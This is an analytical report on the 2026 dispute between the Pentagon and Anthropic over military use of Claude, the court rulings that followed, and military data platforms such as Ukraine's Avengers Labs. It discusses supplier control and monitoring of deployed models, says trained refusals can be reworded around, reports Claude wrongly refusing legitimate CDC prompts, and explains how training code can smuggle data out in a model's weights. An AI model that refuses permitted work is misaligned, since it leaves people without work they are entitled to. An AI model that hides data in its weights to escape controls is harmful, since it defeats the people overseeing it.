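The earlier report that Claude helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign is more specific than anything in the table. But ranking a target could mean weighing the evidence that a building is a missile store or sorting a list that officers had already approved, and an error would have very different consequences in each case.

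The supplier may not know how the military uses its models either. The Intercept reports that an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, he said he didn't know. If a chief executive can't find out whether the company's model was used in such a strike, the company can hardly learn from the mistake or judge whether the military kept to its terms.

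Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic had no objection to the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. This hints that Claude was used in the raid but doesn't show how.

### What dependence on a supplier means

A military depends on a supplier if losing that supplier would do serious damage. That damage includes the harm while the military has no replacement and the harm afterwards if the replacement is worse. The amount the military pays the supplier is a poor measure of either.

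Suppose a model saves each of 10,000 analysts an hour per working day. If it disappears and a replacement takes 30 working days, the army loses 300,000 hours. If the replacement saves each analyst only 50 minutes a day, the army loses about 1,700 more hours every working day after that, which adds up to another 300,000 hours after 180 working days. An army might therefore switch quickly and still lose many hours because the replacement is worse, or switch slowly and lose few because the old model kept running in the meantime.

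By this definition, the Pentagon seemed quite dependent on Anthropic at the start of 2026. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake. Mowshowitz wrote that Claude was the only model on classified networks when the dispute over its permitted uses began, and that xAI and OpenAI had signed contracts but their models weren't ready.

### The move away from Claude

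The administration wanted to end its use of Claude within six months. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the startup Reflection AI (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026)). In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). On 10 September, about six and a half months after the break, Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Claude, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

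The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The last 10% could also be the hardest. In August, officials had already put the figure close to 100%. They may have been counting something different, or one of the figures may have been too high.

Michael also said that the move had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and that Grok was much faster than both. He was in the middle of a lawsuit with Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive not to say that users preferred Claude. It also isn't clear whether users compared the newest version of each model. A comparison of the models' error rates on the same tasks would be much better evidence, but the Pentagon hasn't published one.

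Even so, the switch went faster than one might expect for software in the middle of a war, partly because language models are unusually easy to exchange. They all take text and return text, so an integrator can send the same question to a different model with a fairly small change to its code. It takes longer to check that instructions written for one model still produce good answers from another, get the new model approved, and rebuild any agents that relied on the old model's behavior.

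The Pentagon also had two advantages that it might not have next time. Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the changeover, which avoided a gap like the 30 days in the example, and several rivals had models of similar quality. If Claude had stopped working on 28 February and no other model had been ready on the classified networks, the Pentagon would have had no model to use there for weeks or months. The episode is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon can leave a model supplier when it chooses to, but it does little to show that the Pentagon could cope if a supplier left suddenly.

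Nobody has published the cost of the switch. The hours spent on testing and retraining across a department of three million people may well have been worth more than the Anthropic contract.

### Do several suppliers solve the problem?

Michael's remedy is to use several models at once. A colleague told Vincent that the Pentagon is building its systems to avoid "AI vendor lock". Using several models protects the Pentagon if a supplier refuses its terms or falls behind. Michael considers both risks equally important because the leading supplier changes so often.

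Having several suppliers helps most if they are unlikely to fail together. If each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. But if all three reach users through a single integrator that has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is at least 5%, and adding a fourth model would barely reduce it.

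Maven is roughly in this position. Replacing Claude there was easier because Palantir's software stayed in place, along with its connections to hundreds of data sources, its access rules and its users' habits. Each time Maven replaces an old system, the Pentagon loses an alternative to Palantir. The Pentagon describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, and it owns the data and interfaces, so in principle it could hire another contractor to run Maven. The Pentagon managed without Google after the company left Project Maven in 2018, but that project was small and had few users, whereas more than 100,000 people now depend on its successor.

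Seng (2026), in *Palantir, OpenAI und Google*, argues that the mutual dependence of the Pentagon and the AI companies shifts power from the state to a handful of firms. For model suppliers, the events of 2026 are mostly evidence against this, since the Pentagon dropped the company whose model it relied on most and competitors were eager to take the work. The argument is stronger for Palantir and for the companies that own secure data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are among the few that can host a frontier model for the military at scale, and officials already complain about a lack of secure computing power.

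Open-weight models would further reduce the military's dependence on suppliers' continued cooperation, since their makers can't withdraw them, but the best American one is about six months behind the leading closed models. Using more suppliers also means more work, because each model needs its own approval and its own tests for every important task, and again after every update.

OpenAI says other leading companies generally share its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If they all held to those limits, the Pentagon would have no other supplier to switch to for those uses, however many contracts it had signed.

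## Who decides what a military may do with a company's model

A supplier that wants to keep its model out of some kinds of military work can forbid them in the contract, train the model to refuse them, or keep enough technical control to block them.

| Method | What happens when an officer asks for something forbidden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The model does it, and the supplier can sue or end the contract if it finds out | The supplier can seldom see secret work |
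| Trained refusal | The model declines | It also declines some legitimate requests, and rewording may get round it |
| Technical control | The supplier's software blocks the request, or the supplier cuts off access | It could interrupt an operation |

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, gives the best public account of who controls military use of Claude. The commercial version of Claude has a usage policy, trained refusals, and safeguards that can sometimes block a harmful request. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has fewer protections. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't alter a model or shut it down once the military has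 it. Its bans on certain military uses therefore existed only in the contract.

In 2025, trained refusals in the commercial version of Claude blocked some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked out a fix.

Even when a supplier can't access a model it has delivered, it has some influence through new versions. A Claude model doesn't change after delivery, so Anthropic has to train a replacement if it wants different behaviour. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it, but they may miss a rare behaviour, and a military that turns down new versions will fall behind.

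### What a lawful-use clause changes

In January 2026 Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This lawful-use clause removes the supplier's own list of forbidden uses. The Pentagon is still bound by the law, including the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the laws of war, and by its internal rules, which it can rewrite by itself. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* points out that Hegseth did not withdraw the department's long-standing preference for human control over the use of force, so commanders may interpret it differently.

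The clause gives the military permission to use the model, but the model may still refuse lawful requests. To limit refusals, the Pentagon needs a further promise from the supplier, which is probably why it wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. The supplier can also decline to sign the next contract.

The Pentagon's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and if the work is secret, the people it affects may never learn enough to sue. The permitted uses also change whenever the law or the government's interpretation of it changes, without anyone having to renegotiate the contract. Congress can narrow them by banning a practice, and government lawyers can expand them by reading an old statute more generously.

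### The dispute with Anthropic

By January 2026 Anthropic had relaxed its usual policy for the military, letting Pentagon users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the Pentagon didn't seem to mind these bans. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

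The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to early March, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute was therefore mostly about who had the right to decide how the military could use Claude.

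Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. An Anthropic executive who was there gave the court an account that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

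Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. In its statement, it accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said today's models were too unreliable to power them. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael's four-page memo on the risk is dated 2 March, and Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The government had never before applied this label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation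 Takes Effect* (2026). On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. He also accused the company of demanding an "approval role" in operations, being hostile in the press, and questioning the use of Claude in an operation. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to a 4 December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. The operation he mentioned was apparently the Maduro raid. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about it, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

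### One company, two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
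| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had secret access to models in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. That left only officials' distrust of the company. Lin concluded that they had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment. She also ruled that they should have let the company respond first, and that an American company openly negotiating a contract didn't fit the law's definition of a risk. She noted that officials did not act as if they feared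 sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and other officials were soon discussing how to use Mythos. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority opinion, by Judge Gregory Katsas, and the dissent. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, so the Pentagon didn't need to show a bad motive. In his view, Anthropic fit that definition because it shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon can't rely forever on old versions "trapped in amber". He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. He considered any failure to give notice harmless because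 Anthropic had since asked Hegseth to reconsider and lost.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She said that "manipulate" suggests deceptive conduct because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings on the meaning of "supply-chain risk" are compatible because the laws use different words. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive. The ultimatum concerned a contract term, which supports Katsas. But a buyer that can't get the terms it wants usually buys elsewhere. Hegseth instead tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, which supports Lin.

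Katsas's reading could also cover almost any model supplier, since they all shape their next model through training. OpenAI can update the safety software it runs alongside its models, which gives it more control over a working system than Anthropic had. Katsas could reply that a company that has objected to a lawful use is more likely to train its model against that use. That is a fair point about risk, but it means that being honest about its limits makes a supplier riskier. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar worry about openly stated licence terms in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

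On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court rehears the case, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

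Contractors have had trouble working out what the ban covers. In the California case, government lawyers said that a contractor could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the designation at issue in that case, it could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But in July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, as TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported from a memo obtained by Breaking Defense. A cautious contractor would probably have dropped Claude everywhere, despite what the government's lawyers had said in court.

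### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but says its contract still rules out mass surveillance of Americans and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. In early March, after criticism, it announced additional wording that would bar the Pentagon from deliberately using its models to track or monitor Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. If the wording is as OpenAI described it, the Pentagon accepted something close to one of the limits it had just punished Anthropic for insisting on.

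Anthropic wanted its bans to apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI's published wording on weapons refers to existing law and Pentagon policy, so its limit could loosen if the Pentagon changed that policy. But OpenAI's safety software may make it better placed to notice a violation. In a message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". After the message leaked, Anthropic published his apology for it. He wrote the message within hours of losing the government's business to a rival, so it is not a neutral assessment, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's account either while the government keeps the oversight section of the contract secret.

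Google's and xAI's agreements for classified work aren't public, but both probably include the lawful-use clause that Hegseth required. In January Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would be available on classified networks, and in February he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, although Google's employees had. Google may have privately negotiated limits like OpenAI's, or it may have none.

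### The government's case

Officials' case for the lawful-use clause depends on three premises:

1. Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but they can't remove the head of a company.
2. The law already limits what the military may do.
3. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses could cause a mission to fail.
4. So a military supplier should accept every lawful use.

Anthropic accepts much of the first premise. In a February statement it acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it later said that no private company should have a role in operational ones. The premise is weaker when the work is secret, since voters can't punish a decision they never hear about, and it supports the government's right to choose its suppliers more than it supports any duty on a company to sell.

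The danger of a failed mission depends on how the supplier enforces its limits. If a ban exists only in the contract, an officer can break it in an emergency and the legal dispute can be settled later. Trained refusals and technical controls are more worrying because they could stop the software when someone needs it. A rule that officers must phone the company for permission could do the same, if they obeyed it. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders.

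Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The worry is sensible, because a military that builds its plans around a model needs to know what the supplier will permit next year. But the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude had always been on its list of forbidden uses, and a contract could address the worry by fixing that list for several years.

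### The company's case

Anthropic's argument also has three premises:

1. A developer knows better than its customers where its model is unreliable.
2. The law changes more slowly than the technology.
3. A seller may decline terms it doesn't like.
4. So a company may refuse to supply its model for some lawful uses.

The reliability argument is strongest for weapons. Truck makers set load limits, and nobody thinks this takes decisions away from an army. But the Pentagon tests each version of the model itself and knows more about the missions. A ban based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough. The argument is much weaker for surveillance, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he would presumably also object to a system that collected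 exactly what its user intended.

Law trails technology, but this doesn't show that a company should set the rules where the law hasn't yet. Another company might use the same freedom to forbid things that most voters want the military to do.

A seller's right to decline terms is the most secure of the three. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government can choose not to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs. This argument is good as long as there are other sellers. If every leading company imposed the same ban, refusing to sell would amount to making national policy, and the government would have a stronger reason to compel one of them.

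### A hard case: data the government has bought

Suppose a defence agency buys a year of location records for ten million American phones and asks a model to work out where each owner sleeps, works, worships and protests. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. If that ruling doesn't cover data that agencies buy on the open market, as some agencies have argued, this search is lawful.

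Until recently, labour costs prevented a search of 10 million phones. At one hour per phone, it would take 5,000 analysts a year. If a model could do it for 10 cents per phone, it would cost $1 million. Congress never decided that such a search was acceptable, because it had little reason to consider the question. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the owners as suspicious would affect 100,000 people.

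The government's case is weak here because existing law doesn't limit the search, voters probably wouldn't hear about it, and no operation would fail if the agency had to wait for permission. Anthropic's argument that the law moves slowly applies very well to this case. But Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably never learn that an agency had broken the ban.

Suppose the agency runs the same records through the model to find anyone who was near three naval bases on the nights someone sabotaged ships there. The model examines ten million people's movements and returns four names. Someone would have to decide whether the search counts as mass surveillance, and it isn't obvious that a company's lawyers should. One company's refusal wouldn't protect anyone for long if a competitor would run the search. Only Congress or the courts could set a rule that covered every supplier.

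The government's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons. If 200 drones will reach a base within a minute, officers can't approve each shot, and banning software from firing on its own could get people killed. But armies already have narrow systems for this, and Anthropic may be right that a large language model would be a bad choice for the job.

Anthropic had good reason to refuse to let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance, but it was in a poor position to enforce that refusal. The Pentagon's right to buy from another supplier did not give it the right to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

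### The order and memorandum of June 2026

While the lawsuits continued, Trump issued two directives on some of the same questions. An executive order of 2 June set up a review of new models before their release. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, covers how military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two directives as a shift away from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

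| Subject | What changed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Review of new models | The NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can submit them before release | What happens if a developer declines |
| Surveillance | Agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of Americans | Whether they may analyse purchased data in bulk |
| Contract termination | Agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies | How many refusals are too many |
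| Control of working systems | No company may disable, degrade or materially change one without the government's approval | Whether updating safety software is a material change |
| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon had 90 days to revise its rules | What the new rules would allow |

The review is voluntary and meant mainly to find security flaws, so it doesn't affect what the military may do with a model afterwards. The rule on surveillance bans only what was already illegal, so an agency could still run the lawful search of ten million phones. EPIC, a privacy group that tends to be critical, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum's text gives it a good case on this point.

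The termination rule puts more pressure on suppliers. The law firm Crowell & Moring quotes wording that directs agencies to end contracts "for default or for convenience". Termination for convenience usually means that the government pays for the work already done and ends the contract. Termination for default treats the company as having failed to meet its obligations, which can make it liable for the cost of a replacement and hurt its chances of winning later contracts. A supplier might therefore drop a restriction to avoid a default, even if the agency would have been willing to keep buying the model with the restriction.

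The ban on disabling systems would have changed little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic couldn't access the model anyway. It could matter more for OpenAI's safety software. If the government has to approve each significant update, OpenAI may need the Pentagon's permission to make its checks on the department stricter.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a working system but not who decides which uses are acceptable, and he wants Congress to write the limits into law. Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but he doubts that people will trust this administration to apply its own rules on accountability. He also asks what the country gains by cutting itself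 off from one of its leading AI companies. The memorandum replaced one that Biden signed in October 2024, and the next president could replace it just as quickly.

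## Companies and states that supply military data

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a finished model, but armies also need data to train models. A model learns to recognise tanks from examples, and few pictures on the open internet resemble drone footage of a battlefield. Companies sell armies some of this data, and Ukraine has begun to let allies train models on the data it holds.

### What the suppliers sell

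Some companies sell data labels. One of them, Scale AI, whose advertisement urged Trump to win "the AI war", signed a five-year agreement with the Pentagon in September 2025. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported a ceiling of $100 million for the agreement and $40.7 million for its first project, which was for "AI-ready" data. By May 2026 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling to $500 million, according to *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), a post on the company's blog.

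Enabled Intelligence, a smaller Virginia startup founded in 2020, beat Scale AI to an even larger contract with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government (Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025)). NGA (2024) called the contract, named Sequoia, its largest labelling effort to date and planned to use the labels partly for Maven's image recognition. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* notes that the company specialises in labelling for classified systems. Labelling firms usually keep costs down by hiring large numbers of people in poorer countries, but they can't do this with secret images.

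Other companies sell satellite images to armies, as well as to farmers, insurers and newspapers. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, signed a ten-year contract with Maxar. Maxar's imaging business, now called Vantor, is also one of Enabled Intelligence's partners on Sequoia.

Many phone apps contain code that reports the phone's location to advertising companies. Data brokers, which sell personal data, collect and resell these reports. In 2020 the news site Motherboard found records showing that US Special Operations Command had bought licences for software from Babel Street, including Locate X, which searches phone locations. The next year the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it also bought location data and didn't think it needed a warrant to use it.

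Combat recordings are the rarest product, because only armies at war can make them.

| Product | Seller and buyer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Enabled Intelligence to NGA, 2025 | Up to $708 million over seven years |
| Labels and other data services | Scale AI to the Pentagon, 2025 | Up to $500 million |
| Satellite images | Maxar to the National Reconnaissance Office, 2022 | Up to $3.24 billion over ten years |
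| Phone locations | Babel Street to US Special Operations Command, 2020 | About $90,600 |
| Combat recordings | Enabled Intelligence to approved users, 2026 | Not public |

Location data is probably so cheap because advertisers have already paid for most of the collection.

### How footage becomes a target detector

A company building software to find Russian vehicles in drone video starts by collecting recordings from many flights, with different seasons, lighting and cameras. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so engineers keep only a few from each minute.

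People then draw a box around every vehicle in each frame and name its type. They need rules for awkward cases, such as whether a burnt-out tank counts. A second person usually checks a sample. At 30 seconds a frame, 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for 21 people. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a Ukrainian drone developer who goes by "Walrus" says that good labels matter far more than a good model.

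When training starts, the model's boxes are close to random. For each frame, the training program measures how far the model's boxes are from the human-drawn ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times.

Engineers test the model on footage they have kept out of training. They usually count its box as correct if the area it shares with the box a person drew is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels square, the model's box passes when it is 3 pixels too far to the right, because they share 70 of the 130 pixels they cover (54%), but fails at 4 pixels, when they share 60 of 140 (43%).

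Engineers need to hold back whole flights for testing, rather than random frames. A drone that circles one tank for ten minutes at 30 frames a second records 18,000 nearly identical pictures. If some of them go into training and the rest into the test, the model can get a high score by memorising that tank.

Finally, crews use the detector and report what it missed or flagged by mistake. Labellers correct those frames, and engineers add them to the next round of training. An army at war can do this every week instead of waiting for an exercise, as it would in peacetime.

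### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are vehicles and the rest are things like sheds, wrecks and haystacks. A detector finds 90 of the vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 objects, or 99. It classifies almost 99% of the objects correctly, but 99 of its 189 alerts are false.

| Detector | Vehicles found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
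|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Finds five more vehicles | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Half the false-alarm rate | 90 | About 50 | 65% |
| As above, but only 10 of the 10,000 objects are vehicles | 9 | About 100 | 8% |

Halving the false-alarm rate helps the person checking the alerts far more than finding extra vehicles does. The last row also shows that a detector that is tolerable at the front may be nearly useless in a quiet area.

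Battlefield data can bring this kind of gain because it contains the things that confuse a detector. A model trained on clean pictures of tanks will tend to flag wrecks and decoys, but engineers can train it to ignore them if they have thousands of labelled examples. Battlefield data also helps the model miss fewer real vehicles. CEPA points out that Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage, so a model trained on older images may not recognise a tank.

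It is unclear how large the gain is in practice, because Ukraine hasn't published a test of the same detector with and without its battlefield data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says that its system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets, but gives no false-alarm rate. In the illustration, a detector that found 70 of the 100 vehicles would be right in 41% of its alerts if it wrongly flagged 1% of other objects, and in 88% if it wrongly flagged 0.1%. The 70% is presumably a share of the targets that people found when they checked the footage, since nobody can count the ones everybody missed.

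### Ukraine's two platforms

Ukraine has two places where companies can train models on its data, and press reports often run them together.

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Technology | Palantir's software | Built by the defence ministry's innovation centre |
| Main data | Ordinary and thermal images of drones in flight | 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones |
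| Users | More than 100 Ukrainian companies by June | Ukrainian companies and approved foreign partners |

The Dataroom's main purpose is to help build interceptors that can find and chase Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine in large numbers. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* that soldiers collected the material and that developers must pass a security check before using it. In an update, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, the ministry says the images cover different weather, times of day and sensors.

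Palantir supplied the software and helped set up the platform. The ministry describes Ukrainian companies training their own AI on the data, though the headline of Gosselin-Malo (2026), *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, could suggest that Palantir is training its own. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) points out that the public announcements don't specify who owns the datasets, whether Palantir can keep or use them, or what anyone pays. Palantir said in 2020 that it doesn't reuse clients' data for its own purposes, and its agreement with Ukraine may well say the same. But even if Palantir never copies the data, it learns what drone developers need, and it becomes harder to replace as more companies build their work around its software.

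The ministry's innovation centre, which built Avengers Labs, also develops DELTA, the system that Ukrainian forces use to share maps, video and targets. Most of the labelled frames come from DELTA. On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, announced that allies could train models on Ukraine's battlefield data (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, Reuters).

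The government set the terms the same day in Resolution No. 310, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. A company sends a proposal to the ministry, which has 30 days to review it. The resolution excludes companies that have links to Russia or are under sanctions. Foreign defence ministries can take part unless their country has, for example, serious weaknesses in its controls on money laundering. Every agreement is non-exclusive and must specify where and for how long the company may use the platform.

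Allies have been slower to start than the March announcement might suggest:

- **April:** Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*.
- **August:** Britain signed an AI partnership that made it the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs. Three days later a defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and identifying targets.
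- **September:** The British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for drones that have lost their radio link or satellite navigation (Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).
- **November:** Denmark signed a letter of intent on AI and data (Singsit (2026), in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*), and its new military AI centre signed an access agreement (Teige (2026), in *Danish Military Joins Ukraine’s AI Lab*).

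Three British startups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, had pilot projects by August. Ukraine has not named any foreign weapon in service that uses a model trained at Avengers Labs.

### Training on files you can't have

At Avengers Labs, developers send in their training programs to run on the footage inside the ministry's secure system, rather than copying the dataset onto their own computers as they normally would. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media in *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself". Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, described the arrangement as "direct access" to the footage, but the resolution expressly rules out such access.

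The ministry also strips identifying details from the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. The delay matters because people can often work out where a video was filmed by matching its tree lines and buildings to a map.

A trained model has to leave the system to be useful, and it can carry training data out with it. In 2017 the computer scientists Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that training code can be written to hide the training data in a model's weights while the model still works well. A model with 10 million weights and two spare bytes in each could carry 20 megabytes, enough for about 200 compressed photographs. The ministry can make this much harder by reading the code that developers submit and rounding the weights before it releases them, but it hasn't said whether it does either.

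Keeping the files also gives Ukraine bargaining power. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that a country loses its leverage once it hands over valuable data, whereas partners who can use the data only where it is stored have to keep coming back. The ministry can change the terms or end access, and a partner that leaves loses both the old footage and the new.

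### How much footage is there?

The usual figure for the amount of video is 2 million hours, or 228 years. In December 2024, The Japan Times (2024) reported it as the size of an archive belonging to OCHI, a Ukrainian nonprofit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Ritters gave the same figure for the ministry's platform in June 2026. The older figure for OCHI's archive has quite possibly been misapplied to the ministry's platform.

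Only a tiny share of the footage is labelled. At 30 frames a second, the 5 million labelled frames would make about 46 hours of continuous video, though they come from tens of thousands of flights and so are far more varied than 46 hours from one camera.

Even the labelled collection is only partly useful to any one developer. Another Ukrainian developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a small drone at 200 metres. A company working on long-range Shahed detection has little use for pictures of trenches.

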